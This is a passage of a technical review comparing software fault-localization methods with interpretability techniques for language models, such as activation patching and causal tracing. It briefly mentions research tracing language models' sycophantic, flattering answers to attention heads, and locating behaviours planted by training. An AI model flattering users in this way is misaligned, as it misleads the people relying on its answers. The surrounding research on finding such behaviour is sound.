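In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. By treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

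The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as a single job that grew, though someone else might count two.

Some researchers remain unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, also say that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

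In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which supports part of Cammarata's case. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

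A program spectrum would not capture this, because it records when a neuron is active and not what it contributes. It would combine errors about password crackers with errors about the Gospels, even though "John" might be the right word in one case and wrong in the other. The 1% figure doesn't rule out such mixing, since it concerns unrelated contributions made at the same moment.

Even if each neuron has one clear job, a fault may be spread across many of them, as Eniser and colleagues assumed when they looked for groups of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact.

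Neurons are already useful for some purposes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Program spectra for language-model agents

The actions of AI agents are closer to lines of code than neurons are, since an agent either takes an action during a run or doesn't. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies program spectra to systems in which several language-model agents take turns working on a task. Its tool, FAMAS, is meant to find the action that caused a task to fail.

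FAMAS repeats the failed task 20 times. Agents' behaviour varies between runs, so some of the new runs may succeed, and the tool can compare them with the failures. A language model converts each log into a list of each agent's actions and their results, then groups entries that mean the same thing. Each run serves as a test and each kind of action as a program element. The suspiciousness formula starts from the average of f/F and f/(f + p), the two shares that Ochiai multiplies, and adjusts for how active each agent is and how often it repeats an action.

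In one example, the agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. They searched the web with a badly worded query, tried again later with little improvement, and failed. When the task was rerun, the failed runs often included the same kind of search, while the successful ones usually used a better query. A language model given only the original log attributed the failure to a later step containing the words "file not found".

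Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failure logs in which three human experts had marked the agent and action responsible. A method scored a point only if it ranked the right answer first with no ties:

| Method | Right agent | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24% | 14% |
| GPT-4o reading the log (best of six set-ups for each column) | 55% | 20% |
| FAMAS with Tarantula | 3% | 2% |
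| FAMAS with Ochiai | 54% | 22% |
| FAMAS with its own formula | 58% | 29% |

Tarantula probably did so badly because it gives the maximum score to every action that occurs only in failed runs, so those actions tie. Ochiai did about as well as GPT-4o, so most of FAMAS's advantage came from its new formula. FAMAS still chose the wrong action in about 70% of cases and took an average of 105 minutes per failure, mostly to repeat the task and process the logs.

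Ge and colleagues assume that each failed run contains a decisive error, after which failure is inevitable. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead describes failures as typically building up from small missteps and poor coordination, with no clear origin. For such failures, there may be no single action that a tool should rank first.

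## Testing a suspect by changing it

Baah's *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization* concluded that existing suspiciousness formulas find the program elements "most associated with failures", not the causes. To look for causes, software engineers have built several tools that change a suspect and check whether the result changes too. Interpretability researchers now do much the same with neural networks.

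### Altering a statement and rerunning the tests

Mutation-based localization makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing y with y + 1. It reruns the tests on every mutant and scores each mutant by which tests it affected. It then combines the scores of the mutants that change a given statement into a score for that statement.

The two best-known tools are Metallaxis and MUSE. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) explains that they differ in what they count as an effect on a failing test. Metallaxis counts any change in the output, even from one wrong answer to another. It puts the counts into the Ochiai formula, with f as the number of failing tests the mutant affected and p as the number of passing tests it affected. Each statement gets the score of its highest-scoring mutant.

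MUSE counts only the tests whose result changes between pass and fail. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that altering a faulty statement may happen to fix it, while altering a correct one will mostly break tests that used to pass. A mutant's score is the number of failing tests that now pass, minus a weighted count of passing tests that now fail. The weight is the total number of fail-to-pass changes over all mutants, divided by the total number of pass-to-fail changes. A statement's score is the average of its mutants' scores.

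*Assessing and Comparing Mutation-based Fault Localization Techniques* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and Le Traon, 2016) applies Metallaxis and MUSE to mid(), which should print the middle of three numbers. The mutants only add 1 to a variable or subtract 1 from it. The paper uses the same five passing tests as Jones and colleagues but a different failing one, 3, 1, 5, for which the program prints 1 instead of 3. Mutating the faulty line 7 changes the output to 2 or 0. Metallaxis counts both changes and ranks line 7 first. Neither change gives the right answer, so MUSE gives every line a score of zero.

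Metallaxis also clears a line that coverage alone would leave under suspicion. Line 6, the condition that leads to line 7, runs in the failing test and two passing ones, so its coverage-based Ochiai score is 0.58. Its Metallaxis score is 0 because none of its mutants changes any output.

With the original failing input, 2, 1, 3, the two tools' results are reversed. y + 1 equals 2, which happens to be the right answer, so MUSE ranks line 7 first. But changing x to x + 1 in line 6 makes the program skip line 7 and print 3 instead of 1. This doesn't alter the result of any passing test, so Metallaxis gives line 6 the maximum score.

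| Failing input | Metallaxis, line 6 | Metallaxis, line 7 | MUSE, line 6 | MUSE, line 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.42 |

So even a direct experiment on a suspect depends on which change the tool tries and which input it tries it on.

It also takes a lot of processor time, because the tests have to run again for every mutant. Pearson and colleagues needed over 100,000 hours for 3,390 faults, or about 30 hours per fault, even after optimisations that reduced the computation more than tenfold. Metallaxis can save time by testing only a sample of mutants, according to *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (2023). Some statements have no usable mutants, because deleting a "return", for example, can stop a program from compiling. The extra work doesn't guarantee a better list. In Pearson and colleagues' comparison,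 Metallaxis did better than Ochiai on artificial faults but worse on real ones.

### Halving the difference between two runs

Delta debugging compares a run that fails with a similar run that passes, and searches for the difference that causes the failure. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) applied it to inputs. The Mozilla web browser had crashed after 95 user actions, and the tool found that three of them were enough to crash it. It also cut an 896-line web page to the one line that caused a failure. The case study took 139 test runs.

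Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, extended the method to the values in a program's memory. It works roughly as follows:

1. Pause both runs at the same point and list the differences between their variables.
2. Copy half of the differing values from the failing run into the passing run, then let it continue.
3. If it now fails in the original way, search within that half. If it passes, search the other half.
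4. If it does something else, such as crashing in a new way, try smaller groups.
5. Stop when further splitting no longer narrows the difference.

In Zeller's main example, the GNU C compiler crashed on a ten-line program but not when Zeller removed "+ 1.0" from it. Halfway through compilation, the two runs differed in 871 places. The first test changed 436 of them, and the compiler reported an inconsistent state and stopped. After 44 tests, one difference remained, an extra node for the addition in the compiler's internal tree. Shortly before the crash, the runs differed in 1,224 places, which 15 tests narrowed to a single pointer. That pointer had turned part of the tree into a loop, which the compiler followed until it crashed.

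Mixing two runs can also produce behaviour that neither run had. In *Comparative Causality*, Sumner and Zhang give the example of a program that sets y to 5 if y is above 1 and z is below 6, adds 1 to y otherwise, and then prints y. One run starts with y = 1 and z = 3 and prints 2. The other starts with y = 2 and z = 6 and prints 3. The condition is false in both runs, so only y explains the difference. But copying y = 2 into the first run makes the condition true, and the program prints 5. Delta debugging then includes z in the cause. Sumner and Zhang found this kind of interference in 11 of the 15 real bugs they studied.

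Zeller also points out that delta debugging isolates one cause even when there are several. If either of two differences would make the program fail, the search keeps whichever it tests first.

### Estimating the effect without new runs

Causal-inference scoring is meant to provide some of the benefit of an intervention from the original test runs. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010) introduced it to fault localization. They address confounding, which occurs when something else influences both whether a statement runs and whether the test fails.

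Suppose a program has a faulty condition, and a correct statement s runs only when the condition is true. The results of 100 tests are:

| Tests | Number | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the condition | 60 | 0 |
| Reached it but skipped s | 20 | 10 |
| Reached it and ran s | 20 | 10 |

Among the tests that reached the condition, half failed whether or not s ran, so the estimated effect of s is zero once we account for whether tests reached the condition. Without that adjustment, s looks suspicious because half of the tests that ran it failed, compared with 10 of the 80 that didn't (12.5%).

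Baah and colleagues use a linear regression to make this comparison. The regression predicts failure from whether the test ran s and whether it ran the statement that directly controls s, which here is the condition. The coefficient for running s is the suspiciousness score of s.

*ACDC* (2017) lists two assumptions behind the method, both of which can fail. One is that running a faulty statement causes a failure, but a test can run a faulty statement and still pass, which is called coincidental correctness. The other is that the directly controlling statement is the only source of confounding, but influences can pass through long chains of statements. The method also needs some tests that reach the condition without running s, because otherwise the data can't separate the effect of s from that of the condition. *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization* (Baah, Podgurski and Harrold,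 2011) presents ways to match similar tests and fill in missing comparisons.

*Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) includes the values of variables in fault localization. Its tool, UniVal, trains a model to predict whether each run would have failed if a variable had taken a different value. In one bug in Google's Closure compiler, a condition used "less than" where it needed "less than or equal to". Ochiai and DStar ranked this condition 17th, tied with 23 other items, while UniVal ranked it 5th. A correct loop condition depended on the faulty one. When Küçük and colleagues stopped adjusting the loop condition's score for the faulty condition, the loop condition rose from 18th to 14th, above the faulty condition.

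UniVal took 56 seconds per bug on average, compared with 660 seconds for a tool that reverses the outcome of conditions and reruns the program. But UniVal only predicts what an intervention would do, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on how well it adjusts for confounding.

### Switching off and restoring parts of a network

Researchers can overwrite any activation in a network and let the rest of the computation continue. In ablation, they replace a component's output with something uninformative, such as zero, and measure how much the behaviour changes. In activation patching, they replace an activation with one copied from a run on a different input. Chen and colleagues used activation patching to find the attention heads behind sycophantic answers.

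Activation patching is close to what Zeller did to the compiler. But the compiler sometimes stopped with an error caused by its mixed-up memory, and the search then disregarded that test. A network still produces probabilities from a combination of activations that no real input would cause, so there is no error to show which tests to disregard.

To compare patching effects, researchers often normalise them:

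**normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)**

Here "clean" is the probability of the correct answer in the normal run, "corrupted" is that probability in the damaged run, and "patched" is that probability in the damaged run after one activation is restored. If these are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.50, the effect is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, so the patch recovered half of the lost probability. The effect can be below 0 or above 1.

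Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a version called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. They used 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes correctly. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", causal tracing takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, record every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
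2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
3. In the restored run, add the same noise but put back the clean activations at one token and one layer.

The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. In the middle of the network, the most effective place to restore was layer 15 at the last token of the subject. Restoring that one set of activations recovered a substantial part of the lost probability, though the reported figures differ. Meng and colleagues give an average recovery of 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost, a fraction of 0.47 (the normalised effect). Their appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for what appears to be the same place, which works out at 0.35.

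These activations are the residual stream, which contains the accumulated output of all earlier layers. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, this raised the probability by up to 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention blocks. They infer that the MLP blocks build up the information gradually, which would explain why restoring just one has so little effect. However, restoring ten layers together locates the information less precisely.

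### When either of two heads can do the job

Suppose heads A and B each detect the information a model needs, and either one is enough. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 if at least one head works and 0.10 if neither does. Both work in the clean run and neither works in the corrupted run.

Removing either head A or head B alone from the clean run leaves the probability at 0.90, because the other head still works. But restoring either one in the corrupted run raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, a normalised effect of 1. Both heads therefore rank at the bottom by ablation and at the top by restoration.

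If the model needed both heads, the results would be the other way round:

| How the answer depends on A and B | Share lost by removing A | Share recovered by restoring A |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both heads are necessary | 1 | 0 |
| Each head contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By symmetry, the results for B are the same. The two effects add up to 1 only in the last row, so only there could one read them as shares of responsibility. When either head is enough, the restoration effects add up to 2.

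Sumner and Zhang found a related problem in programs. Delta debugging changes only the passing run, which could miss part of the cause in 5 of their 15 bugs. Their method therefore looks for the smallest set of values that reproduces the failure when copied from the failing run into the passing run, and the passing result when copied the other way. In the two-head example, only A and B together meet this requirement.

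Testing groups of components would reveal such cases, but the number of groups grows quickly. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs.

### Replacement values and later layers

The ranking also depends on what researchers substitute for an activation. For example, one component might output 10 on every prompt, while another outputs 2 when the user has stated an opinion and −2 otherwise. Setting the first to zero may disrupt the whole network, much as deleting a program's first line would. Replacing it with its average changes nothing, because its output never varies. So the first component could rank above the one that responds to the opinion if researchers use zeros, but would rank below it if they use averages.

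Averages have a weakness too, because the second component's average might be 0, a value it never produces. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares both zeros and averages against a stricter approach, which checks mathematically that the chosen components still produce nearly the same output for every value the other components could take over a given range of inputs.

In causal tracing, the size of the noise matters. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the natural spread of the token values. With much smaller noise, the clean and corrupted runs were so similar that the researchers couldn't distinguish the effects of individual states. Apart from this, other kinds of noise gave much the same results.

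Later layers complicate the measurement because they can react to a change. Suppose head X normally adds 3 units to the score of the correct answer, but a later head adds 2 extra units when X is missing. Removing X then lowers the score by only 1 unit. Head Y adds 1.5 units and has no backup, so removing it lowers the score by 1.5. Ablation ranks Y above X, although X normally contributes twice as much.

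Researchers can separate the two effects by holding the later head at its original value while they remove X. The loss is then the full 3 units. Meng and colleagues used this kind of control in the opposite situation, where later layers help a restored activation take effect. They froze the last subject token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values, then restored the residual stream. Restoration stopped working in the lowest layers, which suggests that it had depended on later MLP blocks, but freezing made little difference in higher layers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes path patching, which goes further by letting a change travel only along a chosen route through the network.

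### Estimating the effect of a patch from its gradient

Patching every component separately takes one run per component per prompt, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. Patching each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 prompts would take more than a million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for a prompt from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient, or how sensitive the output is to each activation. Each estimate is the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, multiplied by the gradient.

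This assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two activations. If an activation rises from 0 to 4 and the probability initially rises by 0.02 per unit, the predicted effect is 0.08. But if the next layer responds strongly only when the activation exceeds 3, the true effect could be ten times larger.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares attribution patching's estimates with the results of real patching in several models. The correlation between the two rankings of attention heads ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B, where 1 would mean identical order. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The reference list for that task had 20 heads, so a list of the same length based on the estimates would have omitted this one. A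 correction that accounts for changes in the gradient moved it up to 12th.

### How stable the rankings are

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines methods for finding circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. It reports that importance scores vary from one prompt to the next even when researchers measure every effect exactly by patching. The methods average these scores over a limited set of prompts and apply a cut-off. A small change in the average can push a connection across the cut-off, so similar scores can produce visibly different circuits.

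Exact measurements take so much computation that the paper makes them only for GPT-2 small on two simple tasks. For other models, it uses gradient approximations. Its stability measures also count every connection equally, so a few important connections might appear in every circuit while minor ones vary.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates the effect on the circuit found of drawing a new sample of similar prompts from the effect of rewording them. A new scoring method reduced the effect of resampling, but the paper found that the effect of rewording was widespread. Rewording matters for tracing misbehaviour because a developer wants to stop a model from flattering users however they phrase their questions. The paper also notes that a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour well on one prompt and badly on the next, and that an average would hide this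 difference.

A developer could at least rerun the ranking on new and reworded prompts and see which components stay near the top. Agreement between two gradient-based rankings is weaker evidence, because both may underestimate the same attention head.

### A cause that isn't the fault

*Locating Causes of Program Failures* (Cleve and Zeller, 2005) describes a small program that should sort its inputs. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. Delta debugging traced the failure to a 0 in the third position of the list in memory. Changing that 0 to 7 makes the program print 7 and 11, so the 0 does affect the output. But its value isn't wrong. The fault is a line that passes the sorting function a length of three when the list should have only two entries.

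Cleve and Zeller therefore also looked for the moments when the cause of the failure shifts from one variable to another. Here it shifts from the count of inputs to the stray 0 in a short stretch of code that includes the faulty line. In the compiler, removing "+ 1.0", preventing the extra node or breaking the loop would each have stopped the crash. The developers instead fixed code that had reused a piece of the tree where it needed a copy. Zeller concludes that "the fault is in the eye of the beholder", since choosing that fix required knowing what the compiler was supposed to do.

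The same limit applies to Meng and colleagues' traces. Restoring a state in layer 15 made GPT-2 XL more likely to give the right answer after noise had hidden the subject. Other states might have the same effect, and the result may not predict the best layer to edit. But it does show that changing the activations there changed the output in those runs, which a score based only on observing the model could not show.

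## What the software benchmarks showed and what they missed

To compare localization tools, software engineers run them on a benchmark, a fixed collection of programs with known faults and their tests, and check how far down each tool's list of suspect code the fault appears. For years, researchers had deliberately inserted most of the faults in these benchmarks. When researchers repeated the comparisons on real bugs, most of the differences between tools disappeared and some reversed.

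### Measuring a ranked list

The most widely used measure is the EXAM score, n/N, where n is the position of the faulty statement in the list and N is the number of statements in the program, so lower scores are better. Pearson and colleagues illustrate it with a five-statement function that should compute an average but multiplies the sum by the count instead of dividing. If a tool ranks the faulty statement third, the EXAM score is 3/5. Wasted effort is the number of correct statements a programmer would read before reaching the faulty one, which here is two. Top-N is the share of faults for which a faulty statement appears among the first N entries, so this fault would count towards top-3 but not top-1.

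All three measures assume that the programmer has perfect bug understanding and reads the list strictly in order. The EXAM score has a further weakness, because a small percentage of a large program is still a lot of code. A fault ranked 83rd in a program of 4,408 lines has an EXAM score of just under 0.019. The tool has ranked 98% of the program below the fault, but the programmer would still have to read 82 correct lines before reaching it.

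Soremekun and colleagues report how much code a programmer would read before reaching the fault with dynamic slicing, which follows a wrong output back through the statements that affected it. In small programs written by students, the programmer would read 17% of the code, or 3 lines. In a set of GNU command-line utilities, the figure was 15%, or 81 lines.

Measuring the percentage of code a programmer must read can even reverse a comparison. With the best of the 18 suspiciousness formulas that Soremekun and colleagues tried, a programmer would read 21% of the code in the utilities and 31% in entries to programming competitions, so the formula did better on the utilities by that measure. But it put the fault among the first five lines for only 22% of the bugs in the utilities, compared with 64% in the competition entries.

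*An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* shows the same problem at full scale, on 357 real faults in Java programs averaging 138,000 lines. The mean EXAM score was 0.033, but only 44% of the faults ranked in the top ten. In a program of average size, 3.3% is about 4,500 lines. The mean exaggerates the typical case because a few very poorly ranked faults can raise it a lot, which is another reason to prefer top-N.

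### Small programs with seeded faults

The Siemens suite consists of seven C programs, totalling about 3,000 lines, in which researchers seeded faults by hand. One of them, tcas, averages 65 lines and is the most studied program in the field. Of the 13 earlier comparisons that Pearson and colleagues list, nine used the suite. In one of these, from 2005, Jones and Harrold ran Tarantula on 122 of the faults and found that it outperformed slicing and Cleve and Zeller's search for cause transitions. Later studies, mostly on the same programs, reported that Ochiai beat Tarantula and that Ochiai was in turn beaten by DStar and by Metallaxis, the mutation-based tool.

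The tools did fairly well on these programs. On 74 seeded faults in six of them, Soremekun and colleagues found that a programmer would read 22% of the code to find the fault with Tarantula and 17% with Ochiai. But the conditions were favourable. Each fault had an average of about 80 failing tests and 1,900 passing ones, which is far more evidence than most developers have about a new bug. Most of the seeded faults were also single-line errors, and few involved missing code.

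Before 2017, all the comparisons together had used fewer than 60 real faults, most of them from one program called space. Nobody had checked whether real and seeded faults gave different results.

### Ten earlier results, tested again

Defects4J made such a check possible. Version 1.1.0, which Pearson and colleagues used, contains 395 real bugs from six open-source Java projects, including Google's Closure compiler and a library for handling dates. For each bug, it includes the faulty program, the developers' fix with unrelated changes removed, and at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. The collection has since grown to 854 bugs, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (2026).

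Pearson and colleagues tested ten claims from earlier papers that one tool was better than another. They rebuilt the seven tools on shared code so that differences in programming wouldn't affect the results. They made 2,995 artificial faults by applying small automatic changes, such as swapping an operator, to the statements that the developers' fixes had corrected. The artificial faults were therefore in the same places as 310 of the real faults, and the same test suites exposed both.

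| Earlier claim | On 2,995 artificial faults | On 310 real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ochiai beats Tarantula | confirmed | no significant difference |
| Barinel beats Ochiai | reversed | no significant difference |
| Barinel beats Tarantula | confirmed | no significant difference |
| Op2 beats Ochiai | confirmed | reversed |
| Op2 beats Tarantula | confirmed | no significant difference |
| DStar beats Ochiai | confirmed | no significant difference |
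| DStar beats Tarantula | confirmed | no significant difference |
| Metallaxis beats Ochiai | confirmed | reversed |
| MUSE beats Op2 | reversed | reversed |
| MUSE beats Tarantula | reversed | reversed |

Seven of the ten claims held up on artificial faults, but none did on real faults. Four of the ten were reversed on real faults, and for the other six the difference was not statistically significant.

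The four reversals differ in importance. Both claims about MUSE had already failed on the artificial faults, so only two results changed direction between artificial and real faults. MUSE was the only tool to do much worse than its rival. Its mean EXAM score on real faults was 0.206, while the five coverage formulas scored between 0.040 and 0.048. The other two reversals, between Op2 and Ochiai and between Metallaxis and Ochiai, were statistically significant but small.

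The six insignificant results do not seem to reflect only the smaller number of real faults. Pearson and colleagues averaged all the artificial faults that corresponded to the same real one, which left 310 data points each for real and artificial faults. The differences on artificial faults remained significant.

The mutation-based tools did well on artificial faults partly because one mutation is often enough to undo such a fault. If the fault is a multiplication sign that should be a division sign, one of the mutants will have the division sign, and every failing test will pass. Almost none of the real faults in the study could be undone this way. About 10% of the real faults involved statements that the tools couldn't mutate, and the tools ranked those statements at the bottom of the list.

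Metallaxis ranked the fault higher than Ochiai did for 168 of the 310 real bugs and lower for 124. Yet its mean EXAM score was worse, at 0.075 compared with 0.041 for Ochiai, because it ranked a few faults very low.

On artificial faults, Op2 had the best mean score of the coverage formulas, followed by DStar, Ochiai, Barinel and Tarantula. This matches the order that follows from the single-fault proofs described earlier. On real faults, Op2 came last of the five, probably because most real fixes change several statements or add missing ones, which the proofs don't allow for.

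Pearson and colleagues went on to test 156 combinations of design choices on all 395 bugs. Which bug a tool was looking for explained most of the variation in its scores. The formula explained at most 2% of the rest, although most earlier papers had concentrated on it. The best results came from a new hybrid that averages a statement's coverage score with its mutation score:

| Tool | Any faulty statement in top 5 | Any in top 10 | Any in top 200 | All faulty statements in top 10 |
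|---|---|---|---|---|
| DStar | 30% | 39% | 82% | 23% |
| Metallaxis | 29% | 39% | 77% | 22% |
| Hybrid | 36% | 45% | 85% | 26% |

In a survey that Pearson and colleagues cite, 98% of practitioners said a localization tool would be useful only if it put the fault in the top ten. Even the hybrid managed this for fewer than half of the bugs, and it found every statement that needed changing for only about a quarter of them.

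Researchers who study neural networks often test their tools on planted behaviours, which they have trained into a model themselves. Pearson and colleagues' results are a reason to check whether the best tool for finding a planted behaviour is also the best for one that arose by accident.

### Too few failing tests

Real bugs differ from seeded ones in the available evidence as well as in the code. Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, in *The Impact of Rare Failures on Statistical Fault Localization*, counted the tests in the 395-bug version of Defects4J. Bugs in the Closure compiler averaged 3,348 passing tests and 3 failing ones. Across the six projects, the average number of failing tests ranged from 2 to 4.

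Most suspiciousness formulas use f/F, the share of failing tests that ran a statement. With two failing tests, this share can only be 0, a half or 1, and one more failure could change it a lot. Küçük and colleagues found that its standard error averaged between 65% and 92% of its value, depending on the project. In general, the less precise these estimates were, the worse Ochiai ranked the fault.

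They then merged the test suites of neighbouring versions of the same program to see whether more tests would help. Of the 40 enlarged suites, 35 gave EXAM scores at least as good as before, several of them better. The other five made the ranking worse, perhaps because the extra tests didn't run the faulty code. This modestly supports adding tests, since many of the 35 scores may not have changed. Küçük and colleagues conclude that coverage formulas suit situations that produce many failures, such as when a program automatically reports its users' crashes.

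Faults of omission, where the fix only adds code, cause a different problem because a benchmark still needs a correct location for the fault. Pearson and colleagues accepted any suitable place for the missing code, but earlier studies didn't report how they had handled such faults. Soremekun and colleagues excluded them, since a patch that only adds statements doesn't identify a faulty line. If missing code is harder to locate, as Soremekun and colleagues believe, excluding these faults makes a tool's results look better than they would be in ordinary use.

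### Tests written after the bug report

A localization tool is supposed to help before anyone knows where the fault is, but many of Defects4J's tests date from after the fault was found. In *Revisiting Defects4J for Fault Localization in Diverse Development Scenarios*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues traced the history of 1,655 tests that expose 809 of its bugs. Developers wrote 55% of these tests after the bug report and changed another 22% after it. Only 23% existed in the same form before the report.

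In one case, the bug report dates from August 2007, but the developers didn't add the test that exposes the bug until July 2008, as part of the fix. They named the test after the report. Someone who already understands a bug can write a short test that runs the faulty code and little else, which makes the fault much easier for a coverage formula to find.

To estimate how much this matters, Rafi and colleagues took 118 bugs whose tests developers had changed. They went back to the last version of the code before each bug report and ran the tests as they were then:

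| Ochiai's results | Defects4J version | Version before the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Tests changed later (118 bugs): fault in top 5 | 70 bugs | 3 bugs |
| Tests changed later: average position of first faulty statement | 714 | 2,965 |
| Tests not changed (105 bugs): fault in top 5 | 26 bugs | 6 bugs |
| Tests not changed: average position of first faulty statement | 855 | 2,097 |

Changes to the tests can't explain all of the fall from 70 bugs to 3, because Ochiai also did much worse on the bugs whose tests nobody had changed. Rafi and colleagues found that developers had sometimes added information elsewhere, for instance in code that prepares the program for testing. Some older versions may also have had failing tests unrelated to the reported bug, which would distort any formula's results.

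It is fair to evaluate a fault localization tool using a test written for a particular bug, because developers often write one to reproduce a problem before they try to fix it. But by then a person has turned a vague complaint into a precise failing example, which is part of the work of localization. Defects4J results therefore apply to developers who already have such a test, and much less to those starting from a new bug report.

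### Following dependencies instead of scores

Most of the comparisons above are between tools that score statements. *Programmers Should Still Use Slices When Debugging* instead compares coverage scoring, which it calls statistical debugging, with dynamic slicing. Slicing needs one failing run and no passing ones.

The study used 37 real bugs and 37 injected faults in C programs. On average, a programmer would read 14% of the code (42 lines) with slicing and 30% (157 lines) with statistical debugging. The best strategy, which required reading 11% (35 lines), was to look at the top five statements on the statistical list and then switch to the slice.

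Soremekun and colleagues later extended the comparison to 457 faulty programs. The gap was smaller for the 369 with a single fault, whether injected or real. Finding the fault meant inspecting 21% of the code (40 lines) with slicing and 26% (51 lines) with the best formula. Slicing reached the fault first in 66% of cases. About two thirds of these programs were competition entries, mostly under 30 lines long, so slicing had less unrelated code to exclude.

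The type of fault also affected this comparison. On the seeded Siemens faults, a programmer would read less code on average with statistical debugging (17%) than with slicing (21%). On real faults, the average was still 21% for slicing but rose to 28% for statistical debugging. Slicing reached the fault first more often on both kinds, so for the seeded faults the choice of measure again affects which method looks better.

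Statistical debugging had two advantages. It ranked a faulty statement first for 33% of the faults, which helps anyone willing to look at only a few lines. It also did better on 88 programs into which Soremekun and colleagues had injected about four faults each. Those faults were artificial, though, because the researchers knew of no collection of real programs with several known faults.

### Learned and language-model tools

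Pearson and colleagues concluded that better formulas wouldn't lead to a breakthrough and that tools needed more information. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* supports this. It tested a model trained to combine the scores of several kinds of tool, including coverage formulas, mutation and slicing. The model ranked a faulty statement first for three times as many of the 357 faults as the best single technique did.

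Later tools learned from the code itself. *SieveFL* (2026) compares several of them on 395 bugs from Defects4J. These tools rank whole methods, which are named blocks of Java code, and this is easier than ranking statements. GRACE, a neural network trained on test coverage and program structure, ranked a faulty method first for 192 bugs, or 49%. SieveFL, which uses coverage to discard unlikely methods before a language model reads the rest, ranked one first for 165, or 42%. It was designed to make fewer calls to the language model, so its lower accuracy isn't surprising.

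Other recent work starts from a written bug report instead of a failing test. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such reports from Python projects, each with a copy of the code. *RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to explain what each candidate file or function does and how it might cause the reported problem, then ranked the candidates using these explanations. The right file came first in 85% of cases, up from 71.4% for earlier methods.

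In one example, the Astropy library did not apply a user's number formats when writing a table to a web page. An earlier system, Agentless, picked two functions whose names suggested web pages and tables. The new method picked the function that wrote the table, after the language model flagged it for bypassing the usual formatting code.

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) report the highest accuracy in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* They seeded 610 single-line faults, such as a wrong operator or variable, into short Python solutions to problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Agents based on OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and the open model Qwen 3.8 found between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults without running the code or seeing any tests.

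| Tool or model | What it had to find | Faults | Ranked or named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | method | 395 real Java bugs | 49% |
| SieveFL | method | 395 real Java bugs | 42% |
| RGFL | file | real reports in SWE-bench Verified | 85% |
| Luna 6 | statement | 610 seeded Python faults | 98.2% |
| Sol 6.1 | statement | 610 seeded Python faults | 99.9% |

The rows with different faults aren't comparable. Daxerer and colleagues' programs had median lengths of 8 to 19 lines, depending on problem difficulty. The agents had an exact description of what each program should do and knew that it contained only one injected bug. A developer with a bug report and 100,000 lines of code has neither advantage.

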